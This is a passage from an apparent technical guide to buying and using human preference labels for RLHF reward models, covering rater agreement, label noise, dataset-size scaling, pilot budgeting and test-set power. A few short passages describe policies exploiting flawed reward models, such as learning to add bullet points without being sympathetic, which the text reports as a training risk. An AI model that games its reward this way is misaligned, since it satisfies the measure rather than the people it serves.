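Experts do not reliably agree more than general annotators do. The question raters are asked affects agreement at least as much as their credentials do, although studies measure agreement differently, so their results can't be ranked exactly. Wang and colleagues calculated the high figure for HelpSteer3-Preference after removing outlying ratings and badly disputed pairs. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), similar filtering raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, after the team kept the three closest ratings and removed raters it did not trust. A buyer comparing vendors should ask for agreement figures calculated before filtering.

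### The cost of random mistakes

Raw agreement can be turned into an estimate of how many extra labels a project needs. Assume that each pair has a correct answer, and that each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 73%, q is about 0.84, so each rater is right 84% of the time.

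Take 100 pairs in which A is the correct answer. Perfect raters would choose A every time, a margin of 100 to 0. Raters who are right 84% of the time would produce 84 to 16, a margin of 68 points. In general, mistakes shrink the margin by a factor of 2q − 1. The number of labels needed to detect a margin grows with the inverse of its square, so a label's value compared with a perfect one is

value = (2q − 1)² = 2 × agreement − 1

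When raters agree 73% of the time, a label is worth 0.46 of a clean one, so a team needs about 2.2 times as many labels. The 0.46 is the same as kappa when raters choose A and B about equally often. A pilot with 300 pairs, each rated by two people, would estimate 73% agreement to within about 5 points, which gives a range of 0.36 to 0.56 for the label's value.

The calculation also shows when to remove a rater. A hundred labels from raters who are right 84% of the time are worth 46 clean ones. If the team adds 100 labels from someone who is right 60% of the time and treats all 200 alike, the total falls to about 39. If the new rater is right 75% of the time, the total rises to 69. This may explain why Stiennon and colleagues, who had already dismissed their worst raters, gained nothing by also leaving out those with lower agreement.

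A team that knows its error rate can correct the training loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With ε as the chance of a reversed label, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded choice − ε × loss with the choice reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

This correction removes the bias that reversed labels cause on average, but it cannot restore the lost information. As ε approaches 0.5, the divisor approaches zero and the labels become useless.

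### One rater or three?

A team that can collect three judgments can have three people judge the same pair or have one person judge each of three pairs. When q is 0.84, the majority of three raters is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, or about 93%, which makes their combined label worth about 0.74 of a clean one. Three single labels on different pairs are worth 3 × 0.46 = 1.38 clean labels, nearly twice as much.

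Stiennon and colleagues' data test the majority-vote part of this calculation. Single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched them 77%. The formula predicts 78% for the majority of three if the researchers were as accurate as the labelers. The team still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could label more comparisons.

For training data, then, it is usually better to rate new pairs than to rate the same pairs again. At the lawyers' rate of $4 per judgment, worked out earlier, $500,000 buys one judgment each on 125,000 pairs. With 73% agreement between raters, those judgments are equivalent to about 57,000 clean labels. The same money buys three judgments each on about 42,000 pairs, equivalent to about 31,000 clean labels.

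This assumes that new pairs cost nothing to prepare. Once preparing a pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as judging it, rating the same pair three times becomes better value. That can happen when experts must write each prompt or when suitable cases are rare.

It also assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair. If raters share a bias, such as favoring long answers, they will agree on the same mistakes, and adding raters or pairs won't correct them. Pairs also vary in difficulty. Raters would agree 73% of the time if 46% of pairs were obvious and they chose at random on the rest, where extra votes would be wasted.

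High-quality labels become more attractive as the budget grows. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) tested this on five classification tasks, with high-quality labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets of up to $64, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. The prices were invented and the tasks were simpler than judging chatbot responses, so the dollar thresholds will not apply to RLHF.

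### Repeated ratings in test sets

Repeated ratings are more useful in a test set, because mistakes in its labels make a good reward model look worse than it is. A model that is right 90% of the time would score about 77% against single labels that are 84% accurate, and about 84% against majority votes of three such labels. This assumes that the model and the raters make unrelated mistakes.

Single labels are still better for choosing between two reward models. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that, with a large enough budget, labeling more examples once each gives the best chance of identifying the better of two classifiers. A reward model that picks the preferred response is such a classifier. Their result fails if new examples are expensive or if label errors systematically favor the worse model. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*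 (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings, where rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

Some tests need many raters because they measure the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item can make a comparison of two models more reproducible without increasing the total number of ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took each rater's habits across items into account, and the best number of ratings per item for one dataset rose from 40 to 100. A team can also collect single ratings on most of its test pairs and several ratings on a few hundred, then use the repeated ratings to measure agreement and correct the accuracy figure.

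### Experiments on agreement and noise

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether comparisons on which raters agree more make a better reward model. From Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, they drew four sets of 2,000: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced mix and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set. The balanced mix produced the most accurate model on 1,267 held-out comparisons, and the low-agreement set produced clearly the worst.

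The training sets also affected which qualities the models rewarded. The balanced model's scores correlated at 0.74 with experts' ratings of relevance (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.51 for the high-agreement model. The high-agreement model did better on factual consistency, 0.75 to 0.35. Pairs that everyone agrees on often contrast a good summary with an obviously bad one, so a model learns little from them about finer differences. The random set closely resembled the balanced one, which suggests that a team can get most of the benefit by keeping disputed pairs. The experiment covered only summarization.

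Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, deliberately reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on them. The models kept 79% to 95% of their original accuracy. At the low end of that range, a model that was originally 70% accurate would fall to about 55%, when guessing already gets 50%.

Accuracy held up in most cases because random reversals narrow the gap between two scores but usually don't change which is higher. If 90% of raters prefer A, reversing 30% of labels still leaves A with 66% of the recorded choices, but the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. Shen and colleagues saw the same effect in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. During policy training, narrower gaps make the reward weaker relative to the KL penalty, so a team with noisy labels may need a smaller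 β. The datasets were also large enough that losing some information did little harm, since doubling their size had added only a few points of accuracy.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the training labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. Consistent shifts in how raters used the grading scale had almost no effect. A vendor whose raters answer carelessly is therefore a bigger worry than one whose raters grade a little more firmly than others.

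Real raters make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, whereas these simulations spread mistakes evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference dataset, are noisy, and argues that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. Some of the labels it counts as noisy may reflect real differences in taste. *CleanRM* (2026) also treats error rates as varying from pair to pair, and uses a small set of clean labels to correct for errors in the rest. A team could build such a set by having its best raters judge a sample of pairs and discuss any they disagree on.

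## How many comparisons a reward model needs

Developers have trained useful reward models on as few as 5,000 comparisons and as many as 2.9 million. The number needed depends on how wide a range of prompts the model must cover, which language model it starts from, how noisy the labels are and how closely the compared responses resemble those it will score. A team can estimate how many it needs from a pilot of a few thousand comparisons.

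### The 2,000-comparison threshold

The best-known experiment on dataset size, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. This "gold" reward model scored pairs of responses written by the policy, and the researchers recorded the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10,000 for testing, and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on different amounts of the rest.

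With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Models trained on the smallest datasets had a loss barely below 0.69 (the negative logarithm of one half), which is the loss of a model that gives all responses the same score. Optimizing a policy against these models also brought little gain in gold score. Above 2,000 comparisons, every model improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

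Reward models trained on small datasets did poorly because they had too few comparisons, not because they trained for fewer steps. When Gao and colleagues went through the same comparisons four times instead of once, the gold score did not change at all, but a single pass through four times as many comparisons did substantially better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also recommends a single pass, because reward models overfit (memorize their training examples) very quickly.

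The 2,000 figure is now mainly of historical interest, because the reward models were small relatives of GPT-3 and were trained on error-free labels. If human raters agree 73% of the time, the calculation in the previous section makes 2,000 error-free labels equivalent to about 4,300 human ones. A stronger starting model might need fewer. Gao and colleagues found that larger models did not cross the threshold with many fewer labels, but they warned that this contradicted other findings inside OpenAI and might be a quirk of their setup.

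In a later experiment with human labels, a reward model performed well above chance after only 1,000 comparisons. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on their choices. Its accuracy was 53.4% after 100 comparisons, 67.2% after 1,000 and 73.4% after 5,000. This model was more than four times the size of Gao and colleagues' largest, and it judged only one kind of text. Either difference could explain why it improved with fewer comparisons.

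### What each doubling adds

Beyond the first few thousand comparisons, accuracy often rises by a similar number of points each time the dataset doubles. In those cases, going from 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons helps about as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000, although the second step costs twice as much.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of comparisons affects reward model accuracy for a model that searches the web and answers questions with references. Each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. They trained their final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept another 5,500 for evaluation. These reward models were good enough to be useful. When the largest one picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred its pick to an ordinary answer from the same policy 68% of the time.

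Accuracy gains were smaller in larger datasets. According to Shen and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that accuracy on summaries rose 1.1 points with each doubling of the data, up to about 65,000 comparisons. Shen and colleagues also note that Meta's Llama 2 reward models were still becoming more accurate at 2.9 million comparisons.

Anthropic published a formula that covers both dataset size and model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) fitted it to comparisons of how helpful a chatbot's responses were:

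accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × log(P / 100 billion) + 0.015 × log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but elsewhere it gives log(64) as about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm of 64.

For a reward model with 10 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, the second logarithm is zero and the first is −2.3, so the predicted accuracy is 0.72 − 0.016, or 70.4%. Doubling the comparisons to 160,000 adds 0.015 × 0.69, or about one point, for 71.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a typical price of $2 to $5 per comparison, so the additional 80,000 would cost between $160,000 and $400,000. Gaining five points would take 28 times the original data, or about 2.2 million comparisons. That is close to the size of the Llama 2 dataset, though nobody has shown that the formula holds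 at that scale.

| Source | What people judged | Comparisons | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues | Summaries | 100 to 1,000 | 4.2 |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Summaries | 1,000 to 5,000 | 2.7 |
| Nakano and colleagues | Long answers with references | Up to about 16,000 | 1.8 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Up to about 65,000 | 1.1 |
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness in conversation | Tens of thousands | 1.0 |

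The gains in the table shrink as the datasets grow. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this, but Scheurer and colleagues' own curve also flattens. A constant gain per doubling is therefore a fair approximation over two or three doublings but risky over ten.

Noisy test labels also make each gain in accuracy look smaller than it is. If 84% of the labels are correct, a real improvement of 1.5 points is measured as about 1 point.

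Other datasets don't fit the pattern. Shen and colleagues measured four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. SafeRLHF showed the largest gains, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, depending on the model. Bai and colleagues found no simple trend when they trained on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons instead of their own conversations. Performance changed abruptly somewhere between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. A team can use a published slope to set a provisional budget, but it should replace that slope with its own measurement as soon as it has one.

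### Whether stronger models need fewer

A larger starting model also raises accuracy, but in the early experiments doubling the data helped more than doubling the model. For Nakano and colleagues, each doubling of the reward model's parameters raised accuracy by about 0.4 points. At that rate, the model would have to be about 23 times as large to match the gain from doubling the comparisons. By Bai and colleagues' formula, it would have to be about 4.4 times as large.

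Scheurer and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the same 5,000 comparisons. The model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 69.6%, the one with 13 billion scored 73.4%, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 74.2%. The difference between the two larger models is well within the margin of error. Size also did not make up for a lack of data, since the 13-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% when trained on only 1,000 comparisons, below the smallest model trained on 5,000.

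The evidence on how model size affects the value of extra data is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained more from additional comparisons, while Shen and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the data than models with 350 million or 1 billion parameters. Both results could be right, because a stronger model may learn faster at first and then have less left to learn, and Shen and colleagues used larger models and datasets. If so, a stronger model needs fewer comparisons before additional ones make little difference.

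Modern starting models may also have learned much of what the comparisons would teach, because developers often build a reward model from a chatbot that has already gone through RLHF. Shen and colleagues point out that a preference dataset should help less if the starting model's policy training already used it. The same is probably true of a new dataset with similar comparisons.

Recent results suggest that some systems stop improving after relatively few training examples. *CDRRM* (2026) uses one model to write a rubric for the responses and a second, the judge, to decide which response is better using that rubric. The judge improved markedly as its training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The rubric writer's average score was 85.6 with 1,000 examples and 86.0 with 12,000. The paper attributes this to the rubric, which makes the judge's task much simpler.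 Wang and colleagues' science comparisons, which did about as well as nearly four times as many general ones, suggest that relatively few comparisons can also be enough for an ordinary reward model.

None of these experiments trained an old and a new starting model on the same comparisons, so they can't show how much of the reduction in data comes from the stronger model. The recent scores also come from public benchmarks, and a system may stop improving on a benchmark while it is still learning things that a particular product needs. For general assistants, the 2026 *Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. A team with a narrow task and a strong starting model can reasonably begin with a few thousand comparisons and use the results to decide whether to buy more.

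### When more data does not help

Extra comparisons help much less when they come from a different source than the test pairs. Scheurer and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on two datasets and evaluated both versions on their own test pairs. The version trained on 5,000 of their own comparisons scored 73.4%, while the version trained on 90,000 of Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons scored 68.6%.

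Both datasets contain comparisons of short summaries of posts from the same Reddit collection, but different models wrote the summaries and different people judged them. Those differences mattered more than the borrowed dataset's eighteenfold advantage in size. On Scheurer and colleagues' learning curve, 68.6% corresponds to about 1,400 of their own comparisons. Their annotators took an average of 61.5 seconds per comparison, so about 24 hours of well-targeted work matched the result from the entire borrowed dataset.

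That estimate is rough, because the test set had only 500 examples and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. On a smaller set of 200 examples, the two models scored nearly the same, at 69.5% and 69.0%. The reverse test also favored the model trained on comparisons from the same dataset as the test set, and its result was much firmer. On Stiennon and colleagues' test set, the model trained on their 90,000 comparisons scored 69.3% and the model trained on Scheurer and colleagues' 5,000 scored 61.9%, each with a standard error of 0.2 points.

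Even a small change in the kind of text can affect how well a reward model works. Scheurer and colleagues also used their reward model to choose among several revised versions of a summary. Its choices beat random ones 63.3% of the time, but choosing the longest version did so 65.0% of the time. The annotators had compared first drafts, not revisions, which may be why the model did no better than choosing by length.

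If raters judge a different quality from the one the reward model will be used to score, their comparisons can do more harm than wasting money. Bai and colleagues collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. For example, a model that has learned to reward giving people what they ask for will favor a response that helps with a bank robbery. Training on a mixture of the two sets fixed the problem, which another 50,000 helpfulness comparisons would not have done. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions.

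The makeup of a dataset can matter more than its size when a reward model is tested on several kinds of task. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on increasing amounts of data from each of their four datasets and tested the models on RewardBench, which covers such a range. More data often failed to raise the scores and sometimes lowered them. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat at every size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, a model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

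Combining all the available data doesn't solve the problem either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training reward models on nearly every popular public preference dataset, first separately and then all together. None of these models beat the one trained on the developers' own curated mixture. The developers had an interest in that result, but it agrees with what Shen and colleagues found.

A planner should count comparisons by kind of prompt, because the total doesn't show how well each kind is covered. A medical assistant may have to answer questions about drug interactions, explain test results and calm a frightened parent. If only 300 of 20,000 comparisons are about drug interactions, the reward model has had little direct training in judging answers about them. A product with a wider range of uses needs more comparisons, which is one reason why 16,000 were enough for WebGPT while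 Meta used millions.

### What the theory predicts

Statistical theory helps to explain both why returns diminish and why the source of the data matters so much. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed a simplified reward model that describes each response by a fixed list of d features and scores it with a weighted sum:

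score = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + … + weight d × feature d

The features could be things like "mentions the blood pressure risk" or "gives a dose". In a language model they are the numbers that its last layer would otherwise use to predict the next word, and there are usually thousands of them. Training has to work out the d weights from n comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ, the typical error in the predicted score gap between two compared responses is at most

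C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant that depends on the setting. For 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is only 3, so with thousands of features the error shrinks roughly as √(d/n).

With 4,000 features, the upper limit on the error is about C for 4,000 comparisons, C/2 for 16,000 and C/4 for 64,000. Halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons, and each doubling of the comparisons lowers it by about 29%. If accuracy follows the same rule, each doubling will improve it by about 0.7 times as much as the one before. This forecast is more pessimistic than Anthropic's formula, in which the gains stay steady.

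The theory also suggests why a stronger starting model could need less data. Zhu and colleagues assume that a weighted sum of the model's existing features can give the true reward. A weak language model may have no feature that tracks whether a drug warning is correct, for example, so training has to build one from the comparisons. A strong model may already have that feature, so training only has to set its weight. In practice developers adjust the whole network, so the formula can indicate the shape of the curve but not how many comparisons are needed.

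The limit on the error applies only to the kinds of difference that appear in the data. If raters compare thousands of answers to the ibuprofen question, none of which gives a specific dose, the comparisons can show how much raters value a mention of blood pressure, but they contain no information about the weight on "gives a dose". A million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't add any. If the policy later starts giving doses, the reward model's score for them will be arbitrary.

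A reward model can also misjudge responses that raters rarely compare. If raters compare an unusual kind of answer only once and it happens to win, the reward model may overrate it, and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer will then choose it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases where such a policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, even though the reward model's weights are accurate for the typical pair in the data.

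Their remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the scores of responses that have few close matches in the data. With this correction and adequate data on good responses, the policy's shortfall does shrink as √(d/n). They regard Ouyang and colleagues' penalty for moving InstructGPT away from its starting point as one practical form of pessimism.

A team can also improve coverage by having raters judge new responses as the policy changes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that collects one new comparison per round from the current policy and explores responses that might turn out well. Over T rounds, the total reward lost grows roughly as √(dT), so the average loss per round shrinks as √(d/T).

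The guarantee is still no use for setting a budget, because its other factors can be enormous. One is e^(2r + r/β), where r is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With r at 3 and β at 0.1, that factor is e^36, or about 4 quadrillion. Real systems do far better than such worst cases, so a team has to measure its own learning curve.

### Estimating the number from a pilot

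The measurement takes a few thousand labels and some computing time. For example, a team might have 5,000 comparisons, each labeled once at a cost of $5, or $25,000 in total. The prompts should match those expected in the product, and the responses should come from the current policy. The team sets aside 1,000 comparisons for testing, and should split the data by prompt so that no test prompt appears in the training data.

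The team then trains the same starting model on a quarter, a half and all of the remaining 4,000 comparisons. It should choose the smaller sets at random rather than in order of delivery, since early batches are often worse. It can also train on each of the four quarters and both halves and average the results for each size, which reduces the effect of chance and needs no extra labels. Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a dataset run a similar check and report how much better a model does when trained on the full set than on 10% to 25% of it.

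For example, reward models might score 62.0% with 1,000 comparisons, 65.2% with 2,000 and 68.0% with 4,000. Each dataset is twice the size of the one before, so the sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With each doubling, the best-fit straight line therefore rises by half the difference between the first and last scores, which is 3.0 percentage points.

If the smallest and largest models disagree on 20% of the test pairs, the 95% range for this slope is about 1.6 to 4.4 points with 1,000 test comparisons and 2.3 to 3.7 with 4,000. The extra 3,000 labels would cost $15,000, almost as much as doubling the training data, so it makes more sense to add a share of each later batch to the test set.

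The team can now make an optimistic forecast by continuing the straight line and a cautious one by using the square-root rule. Under that rule, each doubling of the comparisons adds 0.7 times the previous gain, starting from the 2.8 points gained between 2,000 and 4,000 comparisons. The costs below exclude any new test labels.

| Training comparisons | Hopeful forecast | Cautious forecast | Cost of this doubling | Cost per point gained |
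|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 71.0% | 70.0% | $20,000 | $7,000 to $10,000 |
| 16,000 | 74.0% | 71.4% | $40,000 | $13,000 to $29,000 |
| 32,000 | 77.0% | 72.4% | $80,000 | $27,000 to $81,000 |

The first doubling looks like good value, since it should add 2 to 3 points for less than the pilot cost. The team should then retrain, add the new point to the plot and redo the forecasts. Gains in the pilot shrank only from 3.2 to 2.8 points, more slowly than under the square-root rule, so the result will probably fall between the two forecasts.

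The third doubling is much harder to justify because it costs $80,000 and might add only 1 point of accuracy. The same money would buy 16,000 comparisons of responses from a newer version of the policy, which would probably help more if the policy has changed since the pilot. The policy's quality may also level off before accuracy does. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable reward grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

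A team may run out of time before it runs out of money. In the last phase of their project, Bai and colleagues collected 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks. At that pace, going from 4,000 comparisons to 32,000 would take more than six weeks, longer than the typical contract Lambert describes. A team that expects to double its data several times should reserve the raters before the pilot ends and agree on a stopping point.

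Label noise also limits the accuracy a reward model can reach. With single labels and 73% rater agreement, the maximum is about 84%, and most reward models score well below that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* considers 68% to 75% a good result and warns that a higher score often means the model has learned quirks of the annotation.

If the curve is flat, the team should find out why before buying anything. If all three scores are close to 50%, the pilot may be below the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw, and a few thousand more comparisons could still help. The labels could also be close to random, which the team can check by measuring how often raters agree. If the curve levels off at, say, 65% while raters agree well with one another, the starting model may be too weak to detect the qualities they care about. The team can try a stronger model without collecting new labels.

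The team can also use the pilot's test set to check whether a public dataset would be good enough. It trains the same starting model on the public comparisons and scores it on its own 1,000 test pairs. If a model trained on 50,000 public comparisons scores only 64%, those comparisons are less useful than 2,000 of the team's own, and the team should keep paying for labels. If the model scores 70%, the public data match or beat the pilot data for free, and the team can spend its budget on the kinds of prompt where the public data do worst.

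## Testing a reward model, and what happens when it is used too early

Forecasts like those in the previous section depend on small differences in reward model accuracy, which a small test set cannot measure. Even a precise accuracy figure doesn't show whether a reward model is ready to use, because two models with the same accuracy can produce very different policies. Every imperfect reward model also becomes misleading once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point, and this happens sooner if the reward model was trained on few comparisons.

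### How large the test set must be

Accuracy is a proportion, so its margin of error follows the same formula as an opinion poll's:

margin = 1.96 × √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of test comparisons)

If a reward model is 70% accurate on 1,000 test comparisons, the margin of error is about 2.8 points either way, and halving that margin takes 4,000 comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, comes with a reanalysis of a public ranking of language models, in which a third of the gaps between neighboring models were not statistically significant.

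A team deciding whether to buy more data needs to compare two reward models, which is harder than measuring one. Suppose it doubles its data and hopes to see accuracy rise from 70.0% to 71.1%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain (the test's power) at the usual 5% significance level. If it tests each model on a separate set of comparisons, the number it needs for each model is

7.85 × (0.700 × 0.300 + 0.711 × 0.289) / 0.011²

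or about 27,000. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level.

Testing both models on the same comparisons is much cheaper. Comparisons that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, so only the ones on which the models differ affect the result:

number needed = 7.85 × share of comparisons on which the models differ / gain²

If the models differ on 10% of comparisons, the team needs about 6,500 comparisons. The models will then differ on about 650 of them, and with a gain of 1.1 points, the better model will win about 361 to 289. That lead of 72 is well above the roughly 50 needed for significance.

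| Gain to detect | Separate test sets, per model | Shared set, models differ on 10% | Shared set, models differ on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | 27,000 | 6,500 | 13,000 |
| 2 points | 8,100 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 3,600 | 870 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 1,200 | 310 | 630 |

At $5 a label, the shared set of 6,500 costs $32,500, while two separate sets of 27,000 cost $270,000 in total. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, recommends comparing models question by question in this way and calculating a test's power before relying on it. A team with only 1,000 test comparisons is unlikely to detect gains much smaller than 3 or 4 points.

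These formulas assume that the test comparisons are independent, but comparisons taken from one rater's ranking are not. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by resampling whole questions to estimate uncertainty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With an error of that size, a reported margin of 2.8 points should really be about 5 to 7. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to use many prompts with one comparison each.

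### The highest accuracy that raters allow

When raters disagree, even a perfect reward model can't match every label. Its highest possible accuracy on a test set is the majority's share of the votes on each pair, averaged over all pairs.

The previous section's estimate of this ceiling, about 84% when raters agree 73% of the time, assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Depending on how difficulty varies, the ceiling can be anywhere from 73% to 84%. If raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect model matches all the labels on the unanimous pairs and only half of those on the others, or 73% overall. A reward model that scores 72% could then gain at most one point from more data, compared with 12 points if every pair split 84 to 16. Collecting several votes on each of a few hundred test pairs shows which case is closer.

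In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, five designers judged each pair. On average, a single designer matched the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. *TASTE* treats any model accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect, because the likely causes are test data leaking into training or faulty labels.

The 74.1% is slightly inflated because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Five people choosing at random would match their own majority 69% of the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this bias by splitting the raters of each item into two groups. It estimates the ceiling from one group and scores the model against the other. If a model beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper treats this as a sign of a mistake in the test rather than superhuman ability.

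### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better policy

Public benchmarks can avoid the ceiling by using questions with right and wrong answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and questions with several correct answers. In most of these areas, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

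The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each question from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

The benchmark predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Results dropped sharply, though, when the reward model started from a different line of language models than the policy did, or when its training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the benchmark's top scorers failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore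 advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. For a team that collects its own comparisons, this means building the reward model from the same starting model as the policy.

Best-of-n is easier to predict because it only chooses among responses the starting policy already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those in any fixed test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found the same difference between the two methods. It also found that reward models of similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality.

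In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They then used each model to train the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

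The reasons the reward models gave help explain the difference. Lai and colleagues had a stronger AI model check whether the reasons behind each correct choice matched a reference explanation. On human preference data from HelpSteer3, the reasons did not match for 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. For example, a reward model might correctly choose a sympathetic reply for someone whose presentation went badly, but cite the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judgment could learn to add bullet points without being sympathetic.

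Across the reward models the researchers tested, ordinary accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. When they counted a choice as correct only if the model's reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The higher correlation may not hold elsewhere, because the sample was small and included models the researchers had trained themselves, and an AI model wrote the reference explanations. A standard reward model gives no reasons to check, but a team can still test it on pairs in which the worse response is longer or better formatted.

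A benchmark predicts policy quality better when it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models and compared the results with the models' scores on two multilingual benchmarks. Scores on the established one, M-RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while scores on the study's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar advantage for its test of whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Both research teams had an interest in showing that their own benchmark worked, but the pattern fits Malik and colleagues' finding about mismatched prompts.

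### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still make training slow. During reinforcement learning, how strongly the model is pushed toward or away from a response depends on how far that response's score is from the average for the prompt. Scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 rank three responses in the same order as scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but the pushes are 30 times smaller.

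Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training can slow without limit when a reward model gives similar scores to the policy's responses to a prompt, however accurate the reward model is. They measure the spread as reward variance, the average squared distance of those scores from their mean. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so dividing the variance by eight doubles the minimum time.

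They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a gold reward model in place of human raters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy comparisons and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the gold model did, but the researchers had squeezed its scores together. They put all the models on a common scale first, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information. Four of the six show the pattern:

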